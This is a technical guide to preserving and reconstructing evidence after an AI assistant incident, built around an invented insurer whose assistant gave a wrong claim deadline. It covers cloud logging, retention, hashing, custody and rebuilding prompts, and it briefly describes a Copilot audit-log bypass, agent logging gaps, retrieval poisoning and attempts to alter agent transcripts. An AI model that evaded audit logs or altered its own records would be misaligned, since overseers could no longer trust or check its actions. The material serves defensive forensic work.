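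When invocation logging is on, each entry contains the time, a request number, a model identifier, token counts, and the input and output. An entry holds up to 100 KB each of input and output text. Longer texts go into separate files in Amazon's S3 storage, so a customer that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, the AWS log viewer, should also give AWS an S3 location. At 4 bytes a token, 100 KB is about 25,000 tokens, which is plenty for the insurer's usual messages but not for an agent that has been reading long documents.

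The log covers only calls through one address, bedrock-runtime. AWS says it doesn't currently capture calls through another, bedrock-mantle, so a programmer who switches addresses to get a new feature could stop the logging without changing any logging setting. Each log entry records the AWS identity that made the call. For the insurer, this would be the assistant's own credential, so all 20,000 calls a day would show the same identity. The application can attach its own labels to a request, and these are a good place for the trace identifier.

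Google Cloud also leaves it to the company to enable logging. The company then chooses a sampling rate, the fraction of calls to log, which Google Cloud presents as a way to reduce storage costs. At a rate of 0.1, the log has a 10% chance of containing the call an investigator needs. If answering the customer and paying her took two calls, and Google's software picks calls independently, the chance of having both is 1%. Sampling works well for measuring average response times, but an investigation usually concerns one particular message, so the rate should be 1.

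Google's log has a field for the model version, but for Gemini models the entry is often just "default". The log leaves out any request and answer that together exceed 10 MB. It can also cover Anthropic's Claude models, but only calls made through a regional endpoint, because the global and multi-regional endpoints don't support it.

Sources disagree about whether Azure, Microsoft's cloud, logs the text of prompts and responses. *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, by Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, reports that the built-in logs of Foundry, Microsoft's service for renting models, don't contain inputs and outputs. An answer to *How do I see the logs of my model calls*, on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, names two fields in those logs that supposedly hold the prompt and the response. The two sources may describe different settings or dates. A company can check its own account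 by sending a request that contains a nonsense phrase and searching the logs for that phrase the next day.

Microsoft's gateway product, API Management, is better documented. According to *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs*, turning on the log records the model's name and the token counts, and a separate setting adds the prompts and answers. The gateway splits messages longer than 32 KB into numbered pieces, which an investigator has to rejoin, and neither a request nor an answer can exceed 2 MB. If a connection breaks halfway through an answer, the token count may be wrong or missing, which makes the completeness test less reliable for those calls.

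A company that calls OpenAI or Anthropic directly has no cloud platform log of those calls, so its own application or gateway must record them. Some packaged assistants have a compliance interface that lets an administrator export staff conversations, but the export may not include calls that the company's own software made through an API.

### A common format that leaves out the text

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what programs do. It divides a trace into spans, one for each step, such as a search, a model call or a payment. Its conventions for generative AI give the fields standard names, so that logs from different models and tools can be combined. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers most of the fields in the minimum record. For example, it has separate entries for the model requested and the model that answered, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613".

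OpenTelemetry's conventions require recording the type of operation and the provider's name, and recommend recording the temperature, the token counts and the name of the model that answered. The system prompt, input messages, output messages, tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents are all "opt-in", so they are recorded only if someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry says that recording software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and likely to contain sensitive information.

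So a company can adopt the standard, see detailed traces of every request on its dashboards and still have no record of what the model read or wrote. The insurer's trace would show that the assistant searched the store, called the model, ran the payment tool and called the model again, and how long each step took, but it wouldn't contain the figure of 90 days.

OpenTelemetry describes two ways to keep the text. The first is to write it into the spans, which suits testing or a company whose trace storage already meets its privacy obligations. The second, which it recommends for live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, is to store the text elsewhere and put a reference in the span. Engineers can then use the traces daily without being able to read customers' conversations.

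Even with every option turned on, the entry for a retrieved document need only contain an identifier and a match score, so the deployer has to add the hash. An investigator who looks up "doc_123" three weeks later will see the document as it is then, which could be a corrected help page that says 30 days.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels them "development" and, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now maintains them in a separate repository. A company that uses them should record which version it follows, because if a field has been renamed, a search for one name can miss data stored under the other.

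### What the provider keeps

A company may not be able to get a full record from its model provider. Microsoft says that for the models it runs under the label Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's, its software looks for patterns of misuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models do most of the reviewing and don't store the text. Microsoft keeps prompts and answers for its human reviewers, who can read them only if the system has flagged them or they belong to a suspicious pattern. An ordinary customer question, such as one about a burst pipe, is unlikely to meet either condition.

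Microsoft doesn't say how many days it keeps data in this store. An earlier version of the page said Microsoft stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days, as quoted in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Simon, 2025), a customer's question on Microsoft's forum. That sentence was gone by February 2025, and Simon asked whether Microsoft had dropped the policy as well. A company that had planned its investigations around those 30 days would have had no obvious way of knowing whether the policy still applied.

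Customers can apply to have the monitoring modified. If Microsoft approves, it no longer stores text for human review, although automated checks may continue. The customer can confirm that storage is off in the properties of its Azure resource, where "ContentLogging" appears with the value "false".

A provider can agree to keep no content, which is usually called zero data retention. This makes sense for an insurer, whose customers send it details of their homes, accidents and health. But it also removes the only copy of a conversation that the insurer couldn't have lost or altered itself. The agreement doesn't change what the insurer logs, so a company that signs one should check its own logging the same week.

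Some optional features store text in the customer's own account. Microsoft lists several, including the Responses API, which saves message history, and Stored completions, which saves pairs of inputs and outputs. A company may have turned one on for convenience and forgotten that it holds evidence. The customer can delete this data at any time, which is good for privacy but risks losing evidence during an investigation.

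Who holds a copy also depends on how the company buys the model. Microsoft doesn't make prompts to its Azure Direct Models available to OpenAI, so an insurer using an OpenAI model through Azure would have to ask Microsoft for records. That arrangement doesn't cover Claude models in Foundry, where Anthropic processes the prompts. On Google's platform, customers who want certain advanced Claude models may have to let Google send their prompts and answers to Anthropic in real time so its safety team can check them. Google Cloud says this sharing works even if the customer has never enabled its own logging, so Anthropic could have a record of a conversation when the customer has none.

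For a direct contract with a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of days can depend on the product, the features in use and what the company negotiated. The insurer should get the figure for its own account in writing and save a dated copy of any web page the contract refers to.

### The storage sum

The usual excuse for keeping less is that text takes up space. Suppose the insurer's assistant makes 20,000 calls a day, each with 6,800 tokens of input and output together, and that a token takes about 4 bytes:

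- 20,000 calls × 6,800 tokens = 136 million tokens a day.
- 136 million tokens × 4 bytes = 544 MB a day.
- 544 MB × 183 days = about 100 GB in six months.

A cheap laptop could hold that. If cloud storage costs €0.03 per gigabyte a month, storing the full six months costs about €3 a month. This assumes one call per message, and three would triple the total to 300 GB and the cost to €9 a month. Images and recordings would add far more, and services that make logs instantly searchable charge much more than plain storage. But the insurer needs fast search only for the small fields, such as times and account numbers, and can keep the text in cheap storage until someone asks for it.

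Storage is therefore rarely a good reason to limit what a company records from a text assistant. Better reasons concern the content of customers' messages.

### Full text, redacted text or a hash

People tell a support assistant things they wouldn't put in a web form. A customer with a claim may describe an illness, name a neighbour or upload a hospital letter. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of this information at once. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. In its incident response methodology, AWS recommends turning on invocation logs but accepts that some companies won't want to, for privacy or legal reasons, and calls the choice a business decision.

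When full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing either redacted text, with personal details and secrets masked, or a hash together with the time, user and model. The centre says this balances the needs of an investigation against privacy, but the two options give an investigator very different evidence.

A hash lets an investigator check a text found elsewhere, but the text can't be reconstructed from the hash. Suppose the insurer kept only a hash of the passage that the assistant retrieved. If an investigator finds an old help page in a backup, cuts it into chunks the same way and gets the same hash, that is very strong evidence that the model received this passage. If no copy of the page survives, the hash is useless. A hash also can't show that two texts are nearly the same, since even an extra space changes the whole result. Hashing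 each chunk and each version of the system prompt separately is therefore better than relying on one hash of the entire input, which won't match if the reconstruction contains any small mistake.

Hashing doesn't make short personal details anonymous either. An eight-digit policy number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all and find the match within minutes. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret number, prevents this as long as that number isn't exposed.

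Redacted text is much more useful to read, but its quality depends on the masking program. A program that removes every name may still leave "the dentist opposite the station", which can identify someone in a small town. If it also removes every date and number, it might turn "you have 90 days" into "you have [NUMBER] days", which destroys evidence without protecting anyone. Redaction also changes the input, so investigators can't replay the original from the redacted text. Using the same label for a person throughout, such as CUSTOMER_1, at least keeps the conversation intelligible.

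The insurer can make this choice separately for each part of the input. System prompts and help pages normally contain no personal data and are shared by thousands of requests, so the insurer can keep one full copy of each version for years and put only its hash in the log. Customers' messages and the assistant's answers exist nowhere else, and a hash can't be turned back into text. For these, it seems better to log the full text, delete it sooner and limit who can read it than to keep a hash permanently.

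How long to keep logs is hard to decide, but six months seems safer than 30 days, given the 70-day median in Manifold Security's ledger. Some companies also have a legal minimum, such as the EU AI Act's log-keeping duty for high-risk systems.

### Secrets, readers and tampering

Logs can contain passwords and access keys as well as personal data. A customer may paste her password into the chat, or a programmer may put an access key in a tool's settings, and the log copies it with the other arguments. Anyone who can read the log can then use the key. The application should remove credentials before writing each entry, because removing them later means finding every copy and backup. If a key is still logged, replacing it is safer than relying on having deleted every copy.

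Few people need to read the conversations. AWS advises giving each person the least access their job requires and masking sensitive data in the log viewer. The insurer could let engineers see times, token counts and errors, but require a second person's approval and a written reason before anyone opens a customer's text. These approval records are useful in a dispute because they show who could have copied or leaked a conversation.

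The people who run the assistant shouldn't be able to edit its log, because an investigation may turn out to be about their mistake. TechTarget recommends immutable records, which people can add to but not change. A company can mostly achieve this by sending the log to a separate account with storage that blocks changes for a fixed period.

A hash chain makes changes visible even if someone gets around this. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash in every later entry, which is possible for someone who controls the whole log. So the company regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service or its auditor. Anyone who checks the log against the outsider's copy can then detect changes to earlier entries.

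A company can keep a log that nobody can alter and still delete customers' data on time by putting only a hash of each conversation in the log's hash chain and storing the text separately. It can then delete the text when its retention period ends and still verify the chain.

An attacker, or an embarrassed employee, may find it easier to turn logging off than to alter the logs. On Bedrock, CloudTrail records changes to the logging settings, and AWS lists these changes among the signs of tampering. An alert on them adds almost no work, because they should rarely happen in normal operation.

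### When the log itself is wrong

None of this helps if the log entry was never written. In July 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, a security company, was testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When Copilot summarises a file for an employee, the employer's audit log normally shows that it opened the file on that person's behalf. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that when the researcher asked for a summary that didn't link to the file, no entry appeared. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have read confidential files this way without the audit log showing it.

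Pistachio reported the flaw to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and scheduled a full fix for August 17. Microsoft didn't issue a public vulnerability number, and on August 14 it told Pistachio that it had no plans to notify customers. According to Pistachio, Microsoft reasoned that the fix would reach customers automatically and they didn't need to do anything. But the fix couldn't add the missing entries to old logs, and a company investigating a leak from that June would want to know that its log might have gaps.

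The details come from Pistachio, which found the problem. It adds that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier, which makes a mistake less likely. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, notes that there were no reports of direct harm, but it relies on press coverage rather than an independent test. Pistachio's weakest claim is that any company that used Copilot before August 18 probably has an incomplete log. It argues this because the researcher first ran into the problem by accident, but its screenshots show only the deliberate version, and it doesn't estimate how often the accidental one happened.

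A second case involved the settings of AI agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes tests of Microsoft's agent-building tool, done for the monitoring company Datadog. From at least August 29 to September 25, 2025, four kinds of change left no entry in the log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations and published the altered agent without leaving a record of those changes. Microsoft fixed the logging by early October. In November, two of the four kinds of change were again missing from the log, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem.

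Knowles found the gaps by making a new agent, performing each action that ought to appear in the log, waiting 24 hours and checking the log. Any deployer can do the same. Because the gaps came back after the repair, a single test isn't enough. Every week, the insurer could run a scripted conversation that retrieves a known chunk and makes a one-cent test payment, and have a program check every field in the minimum record. Some scripts should include unusual requests, such as asking for an answer that doesn't mention its sources. In the insurer's own application, the code that fetches a passage should write the log entry, so that the entry doesn't depend on what the model cites.

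Comparing independent records also helps. Each goodwill payment in the finance department's ledger should have a matching tool call in the assistant's log. If one doesn't, either the log is incomplete or something other than the assistant made the payment.

### What the invented insurer had kept

The insurer's engineers had set up the application to record more than the default logs would have. For every call, it recorded a trace identifier, the time, the customer's account, the model name it requested and the one it got back, the temperature, the system prompt's version number, and the token counts. It also kept the customer's message, the model's answer, the tool calls with their results, and the identifier and hash of each retrieved chunk.

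The log did not keep the assembled context window. Each new message resends the earlier ones, so the privacy team worried about storing long conversations repeatedly, and the engineers agreed to save a hash of the whole input instead. The text of the chunks therefore exists only in the retrieval store, which staff edit every working day, and in any snapshots someone has taken. The log also doesn't record filter decisions or changes to the payment settings. It deletes each record after 30 days, and the customer complained on the twelfth day, so the insurer has 18 days left.

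## Preserving the evidence in the first hours

The invented insurer's serving log will delete the customer's record in 18 days, and some other evidence will disappear sooner. It makes sense to copy whatever will disappear soonest first and look for causes afterwards.

### Nine kinds of evidence, from seconds to years

Investigators of ordinary computer incidents already work this way. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite RFC 3227, a guideline on collecting digital evidence, which puts the processor and memory first, then disks, and archives last. They argue that AI evidence fits this order badly because how quickly it disappears depends on the stage of the pipeline that produced it. They propose a nine-level order of volatility for AI systems, from the quickest to disappear to the slowest. The last column of the table below applies it to a deployer that calls a model by API.

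| Level | Evidence | How it disappears | Can the deployer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips that run the model | New work overwrites it, sometimes within the same request | No |
| 2 | Assembled context window | It usually goes when the request ends | Only if the application saved it |
| 3 | Requests, answers and tool calls in transit | They are gone on arrival | Only if something was capturing the traffic |
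| 4 | Memory of the servers that run the application | A restart clears it | On its own servers, with difficulty |
| 5 | Serving logs | Automatic deletion | Yes, if logging was on |
| 6 | Retrieval store | Edits, deletions and re-indexing | Yes |
| 7 | Tool-call traces and an agent's stored memory | Later activity or automatic deletion | Yes, if the software recorded them |
| 8 | Model weights | The provider replaces or retires the model | No |
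| 9 | Training data and its history | Rarely | No |

By the time a customer complains, levels 2 to 4 are lost unless the deployer was already recording them. The deployer never had access to levels 1, 8 and 9. It can still preserve the logs, the retrieval store and the traces.

The ranking of those three depends on the company. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put logs ahead of the retrieval store, but the insurer keeps its logs for 30 days, while someone could edit its retrieval store at any time. A deployer should reorder the list by its own deletion dates.

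Stored memory can also change faster than its place near the bottom implies. OpenClaw, an open-source software agent, may keep a list of the files it put into the model's context. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, warns that this list can be missing or show only the latest state. Someone who keeps chatting with the agent to find out what went wrong may therefore overwrite the record of which files were in context during the incident.

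Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe what they call the volatility reachability inversion. The most fleeting evidence survives only if somebody arranged to record it beforehand, while the most durable evidence, such as training data, usually belongs to the provider. The durable evidence is often also the most useful for tracing a fault to its source, so the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the first party harmed to get.

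This argument is convincing when the fault lies in the model, as in their example of a hypothetical financial firm, but they don't estimate how often that happens. When the cause is a badly edited help page, the best evidence is in the deployer's own retrieval store, and the main danger is that the deployer will overwrite it.

### What to do, in order

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident. SC Media, a security news site, likewise advises collecting an agent's prompts, permissions, action log and settings before anything changes them. For a deployer like the insurer, this means taking seven steps.

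1. **Stop automatic deletion** of logs, chat transcripts, backups and old snapshots. This also keeps other customers' data longer than planned, so someone should write down the reason and a date for reviewing it.
2. **Export the affected traces** in their original format. An export should cover the whole conversation and include the model's raw output, because asking the model again may give a different answer.
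3. **Copy the settings and prompts in force,** both those from the time of the incident and those running now. If no old copy exists, the current one is still worth having, as long as its label gives today's date.
4. **Snapshot the retrieval store,** and move earlier snapshots somewhere that the normal rotation can't overwrite them.
5. **Save the records held by the tools,** such as the payment system, the email service and the customer database. SC Media notes that one change by an agent can set off automated work in other systems, so the search has to follow the action outwards.
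6. **Ask the provider to preserve its own records,** even if the contract gives the deployer no right to see them. The request should name the account, the model, the time in UTC and the provider's request numbers.
7. **Repair the fault.**

With enough people, steps 2 to 6 can happen at the same time. If someone is about to re-index the store, step 4 should come first.

The first step works only if the logs exist. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says responders have many times asked a client for logs and been told three days later that the client couldn't find them or had never stored them. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what data left a company, but they are frequently gone by the time anyone calls LevelBlue.

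Wityak is talking about shadow AI, employees' use of AI tools their company hasn't approved. A company should know its own assistant's logs better than those of unapproved tools, but it can easily make the same mistake. Asking within the first hour for an actual log entry from the day of the incident is a better test than asking whether logging is on.

### An export that still makes sense later

An export can contain every log entry and still lose the connections between them. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 cases from saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. The agents had used short labels such as "in-3" to name the inputs they relied on, and a separate table matched each label to a record. Yun and colleagues gave two language models the logs, with and without that table, and asked which record the agent had cited.

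In 28 cases the answer depended on the table. Without it, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unsupported claims about the source in 26 cases. In 22 of those 26 it happened to be right, so anyone comparing its answers with the full records would have thought it was doing well. With the table, it reached supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple matching program declined to answer in every case without the table and answered all 28 correctly with it.

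The experiment covers one simulated bank, and Yun and colleagues deliberately removed the table that links labels to records, so the results don't show how often real exports lack one. They recommend keeping that table, the user's actual request, and the tool calls and results in order. The insurer's log identifies each retrieved chunk by number and hash, so an outside investigator also needs the part of the store that links a number like 18233 to its text.

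### What a usable store snapshot contains

A folder of the original documents isn't enough, because the assistant never searched those documents directly. A usable snapshot contains:

- **The source documents,** so that an investigator can see whether the software garbled a table or cut a sentence in half.
- **The chunks,** with their identifiers and hashes.
- **The embeddings** that the search compared.
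- **The embedding model's name and version,** because the same model has to turn the customer's question into numbers.
- **The index and its settings,** including any filters and the number of chunks it returns.
- **Access rights:** who could edit each document, and which users' questions could retrieve it.
- **Edit history,** with the account and time for each change.

The index lets the software find close matches without comparing a question with all 40,000 chunks. Many indexes are approximate, which makes them faster, but rebuilding one from the same texts can change its results.

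In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) found that rebuilding the default vector index in Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, changed the results of 3 out of 33 queries, although the embeddings were identical. Another index, hnswlib, was reproducible at its default setting only when built in a fixed order, one step at a time. Adding a document and then deleting it changed Elasticsearch's keyword ranking, because the program keeps deleted documents for a while.

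When Suzuki ran the whole system on a different model of graphics chip, every document's embeddings changed slightly, and 126 of 776 assessments received different passages. Differences in how the chips read scanned pages may account for some of these. The study is a preprint by one company's researcher, and nobody outside the company has reproduced it. But saving the finished index costs little, and investigators then don't have to work out whether a rebuilt one would behave the same way.

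The choice of embedding model makes a much bigger difference. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, searched the same 5,000 documents with three embedding models. On average, any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. In a separate test, adding about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920 pushed out roughly a fifth of the earlier top 50, while the remaining results kept their order. The percentages will differ for an assistant that retrieves a handful of chunks, but searching today's store is a poor way to find out what the assistant retrieved two weeks ago.

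### How often to take one

If a company takes a snapshot every seven days, it is certain to catch only states that last at least seven days. If a shorter error is equally likely to begin at any point in the week, the chance of catching it is its length in days divided by seven.

In the invented case, someone introduced an error into a help page four days before the assistant's answer, and a colleague corrected it five days after. The wrong text was in the store for nine days, so the weekly snapshot was certain to capture it. The snapshot would have had a 43% chance of capturing an error that lasted three days, even if that error had misled the same customer.

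The insurer could afford to take daily snapshots. If each embedding has 1,536 numbers of 4 bytes, the 40,000 embeddings take up about 250 MB, and the text adds perhaps 50 MB. A year of daily copies comes to about 110 GB, or €3.30 a month at the storage price assumed earlier for logs. Source documents and the index would add to this. A store that keeps every old version of a chunk, with the dates when it was live, would preserve a record of even an error that lasted an hour.

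### Custody of something that keeps changing

The insurer has to make a dated copy of the live retrieval store and hash the copy, because the next ordinary edit to the store will change the store's hash. With a seized laptop, an investigator can hash the original disk, lock the laptop away and check the hash a year later.

If staff keep editing while the insurer copies the texts, the copy may mix old and new versions that never existed together. Many databases have a snapshot function that prevents this. If the insurer's database has none, the insurer can block edits until the copy is finished. Either way, the record should give the copy's start and end times.

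As with the log, it helps to hash every chunk and settings file separately. The team can then list the hashes in one file (a manifest) and hash that too. Suzuki's system records a hash after every stage, from reading a document to writing an assessment, so the first hash that differs between two runs shows the stage where they diverged.

A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. If an employee altered the log on day 5, a hash computed on day 12 would match the altered version. Yun and colleagues likewise note that hashes and retained originals help reveal later changes, but that establishing that a record is genuine takes separate work. Sending the hash to an outsider immediately at least establishes its date. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes doing this continuously, with blockchain-anchored hashes of an agent's messages, approvals and tool calls. It illustrates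 the proposal with a scenario but does not test it. It also mentions attempts to alter transcripts in the Hugging Face incident, which are a good reason to deny AI agents write access to wherever the evidence is stored.

The team should also check the clocks. The customer's screenshot shows her phone's time, the application records times in UTC, and the payment system's clock may run a few seconds fast. The team should note how far off each clock is and keep the original timestamps unchanged.

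The chain of custody is then a plain list of what people did. On the insurer's first morning it might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | Log administrator | Paused the 30-day deletion of the serving log |
| 10:10 | First engineer | Exported the customer's conversation and recorded its hash |
| 10:35 | Second engineer | Copied four weekly store snapshots to locked storage and hashed each one |
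| 11:20 | Investigator | Made a working copy of one snapshot and confirmed that its hash matched |

Investigators do all analysis on working copies. If they use an AI tool to read the copies, they should run it in isolation, because text that manipulated the assistant might manipulate the tool too. CoSAI warns that attackers can target forensic AI tools.

### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

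While the team copies the evidence, the assistant may still be misleading customers. CoSAI asks companies to contain an incident without destroying evidence, document each action, and preserve the state of the vector database (the part of the store that holds the embeddings). It also lists copies of the model's weights as evidence to preserve, but a company that rents access to its model can't make them.

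Some of the containment measures on CoSAI's own list destroy evidence if nobody has made a copy. For assistants with memory, it suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. The framework's sample playbook for retrieval poisoning has a similar problem. It deals with manipulated tags, the labels attached to items in the store, and its response has five steps:

1. Temporarily remove the suspicious item from the index.
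2. Alert the people responsible for the tags.
3. Have them review and clean the tags.
4. Rebuild the index.
5. Log the incident.

None of the steps makes a copy. Removing the item from the index doesn't destroy it, but cleaning its tags can erase the manipulated version, and rebuilding the index replaces the one that produced the bad results. The playbook for poisoned agent memory is better because analysts get a snapshot of the memory and the trace logs before anyone deletes a record.

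A company that automated this playbook as written could delete the evidence every time it detected an attack. The playbooks are samples, and a team that had also read the framework's general advice would make copies first. But CoSAI (2025) calls them "immediately usable" in its announcement, and they use CACAO, a standard format for playbooks that software can run. Adding a step at the start to copy the item, its tags and the current index would fix the problem.

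The insurer has several ways to limit the harm:

| Option | What it stops | Effect on the evidence | Cost to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the payment tool | Payments, but not wrong answers | Very little, if someone copies the permissions first | Staff handle about 150 goodwill payments a day |
| Send deadline questions to staff | Wrong deadlines, when the filter recognises the question | Adds a filter, which the team must record | More work for the claims department |
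| Remove one document | Answers based on that document | Changes the store, so the snapshot must come first | Low, but the team has to know which document |
| Route customers to a repaired copy | Whatever the repair fixes | Keeps the original available for tests | Two systems to run, and some preparation |
| Shut everything down | All new answers and payments | Clears server memory, and some cloud servers lose their local disks | Staff face 20,000 messages a day |

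Routing customers to a copy lets the team test the original without hurrying. The original must be unable to make real payments during those tests, and it still calls the provider's model, which the provider may change at any time. A full shutdown can lose evidence that blocking a single tool would preserve, and it may not stop payments already waiting in another system.

How long the team can wait depends on how quickly the harm is growing. At the 10 bad answers a day assumed earlier, an hour spent copying would allow less than one more on average, and the insurer can contact any customer affected afterwards. If an agent is deleting records or sending customers' data to a stranger, someone should cut off its access immediately and accept the loss of evidence. Where possible, they should block it in the system the agent is using. If the payment department blocks the assistant's credential,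 for example, the assistant's own settings stay unchanged for investigators to copy.

For the insurer, blocking payments and sending deadline questions to staff seems a sensible combination. Both take effect quickly, and neither changes the store.

### What was left on day 12

Nobody at the insurer yet knows about the help page. The colleague who corrected it on day 5 thought it was an ordinary typing error and had no reason to keep the wrong version. By the morning of day 12, the following evidence about the customer's request has gone:

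- **The memory of the provider's chips,** within moments of the answer.
- **The assembled context window,** which the application hashed and discarded on day 0.
- **The traffic between the application and the provider,** which nobody was capturing.
- **The application servers' memory,** when a software update restarted them on day 3.
- **The wrong passage in the live store,** when the colleague corrected the page on day 5.
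- **The web server and firewall logs,** which the insurer deletes after 7 days.
- **The payment system's detailed technical log,** which it deletes after 10 days. The ledger entry remains.

The serving log is intact, and the document system's edit history includes both changes to the help page. The insurer also keeps its last four weekly store snapshots, taken 12 and 5 days before the answer and 2 and 9 days after it. Only the day 2 snapshot contains the wrong text, and the normal rotation would have deleted it on day 30. That snapshot includes the chunks, embeddings and index settings, but not the access rights or the embedding model's version. The engineers copy those from the live system and label them as of day 12.

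The log administrator pauses deletion for the whole serving log, not just this customer's records, because other customers may have asked about deadlines on the day of the bad edit, four days before she did. Any records from that day were due to be deleted in 14 days. The insurer's log never stored the provider's request numbers, so the insurer writes to the provider, identifies the calls by account, model, time and token counts, and asks for written confirmation that the provider is keeping whatever records it still has.

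## Rebuilding what the model was told

The invented insurer has only a hash of the text the model received when the customer asked about her deadline. The engineers have to reconstruct that text word for word from the evidence they saved. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which merely rewording or reformatting a prompt changed how accurately a model answered.

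The best way to rebuild the request is to use the application itself. On a test machine, the engineers install the version that was running on day 0, disconnect it from the model and the payment system, feed it the old records and save the request it assembles. Someone who assembles the request by hand will probably get the line breaks and the labels between passages wrong. If the old version no longer runs, its code at least shows the order of the pieces.

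### Finding the right call

An investigator can use the customer's account number to find her conversation, and the trace identifier to find everything the application did for one message. Her question about the deadline produced two model calls. In the first, the model wrote the sentence about 90 days and requested the €200 payment. In the second, it confirmed that the money was on its way. Both mistakes are in the output of the first call, so that is the call to rebuild.

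A trace can also contain calls that have little to do with the answer. Some of the coding agents that Paixão and colleagues examined first send the user's message to a helper model, for example to get a title for the session. If a call times out and the application retries it, the log has two nearly identical entries, only one of which produced the text the customer saw. Comparing each output with the customer's screenshot usually shows which one.

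If a step loses the identifier, the log will contain a search that can't be linked to a message, or an answer that needed a search but has none linked to it. The engineers then have to match records by time, which requires knowing how far apart the clocks are. They can measure the difference using the insurer's 150 goodwill payments a day, because each appears in both the assistant's log and the payment ledger. If the ledger's time is typically four seconds earlier, the engineers add four seconds to every ledger entry. Without that correction, a payment can seem to happen before the model requested it. A difference of exactly one or two hours usually comes from a time zone. The customer's phone showed 14:07 and the log has 12:07 UTC, because her country was on summer time, two hours ahead of UTC.

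### Which system prompt was in force

The log entry records the system prompt as version 37. This is enough to identify the prompt if nobody can edit a version after publishing it and the number covers the whole prompt. The insurer's prompt combines three files: general instructions, rules for claims, and a text about household policies. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) found in *Prompting in the Wild* that open-source developers also often keep parts of a prompt in separate places in the code and join them only when calling the model. An earlier project had collected 61,448 prompts from such code, but many were fragments, some only a few words long. An investigator who searches the code for the prompt can also mistake a fragment for the whole.

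If the log has no version number, the investigator has to work from the change history. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026), a study plan, describes a simple way to do this for coding agents, which read their instructions from a file stored with the code. For each change to the code, the researchers will retrieve the instruction file as it stood at that point. For an application on a server, the investigator also needs a record of deployments, because the change history shows only when somebody saved a new prompt. The model receives the prompt only after the company deploys it, and some servers may keep using the old one for a while.

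The date alone may not identify which version of the instruction file the model received. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes one project that changed its file 49 times in 19 days, or two to three times a day, and another that made 11 changes in 148 days. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that between 59% and 67% of such files changed more than once. If the engineers pick the wrong version, the rebuilt request will usually differ in length from the original, unless the edit was very small.

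### Her data, the conversation and the passages

A system prompt often has placeholders that the application fills in for each user, such as a name, a policy type or today's date. The engineers need the values from day 0. If the customer has since renewed her policy or moved house, the current database will hold different values, and the rebuilt request may differ from the original by a few tokens. A backup of the database can supply the old values.

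The model also may not have received the full conversation. Applications save money and space by dropping the oldest messages or replacing them with a summary. If the application shortened the conversation and the engineers use the full version, the rebuilt request will be longer than the original. Summaries are harder to reconstruct than dropped messages because a model wrote them in a separate call and would probably word them differently today, so the engineers have to find the original summary in the log.

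The retrieved chunks come last. The log may list them by match score while the application sends them in a different order, such as that of the documents they came from. Comparing token counts won't catch a wrong order, because the length barely changes, but comparing hashes of the whole input will.

### Calibrating the count

The provider counted 6,412 input tokens for the customer's request. Before the engineers compare that figure with their own count, they need to know how the two counts differ when no text is missing. The provider usually adds markers between messages and counts them, and the engineers' counting program may split words differently from the model. A 3% error on a request this long would be about 190 tokens, which could lead the engineers to search for missing text when there is none, or to overlook text that is missing.

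The engineers can measure the difference on requests whose full text they can confirm with the saved hashes. They pick 40 requests from day 0 in which customers only said hello or thank you, so the application retrieved nothing. They rebuild each request and hash it.

At first none of the 40 hashes match, because the prompt contains the current time to the second and the application fills it in slightly before it writes the log entry. When the engineers try each of the five seconds before the logged time, all 40 match. They now have 40 texts that they know are complete. For these, the provider's token count is higher than theirs by 18, plus 4 for each message. The customer's request contains five messages (two earlier questions, two replies and the question about the deadline), so the difference should be 18 + 5 × 4 = 38 tokens.

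Requests from the same day are better for this than new test requests, because the provider may have changed its additions since then. Some providers report cached tokens (input they have recently processed and stored) separately from the main count. Anyone who overlooks this may think a rebuilt request is thousands of tokens too long.

### The 522 missing tokens

The first attempt at the customer's request gives these figures:

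| Part of the request | Tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt version 37, with her details filled in | 2,140 |
| Tool definitions | 860 |
| Four earlier messages | 690 |
| Her question | 42 |
| Four retrieved chunks, with their labels | 2,120 |
| The provider's additions, from the calibration | 38 |
| **Rebuilt request** | **5,890** |
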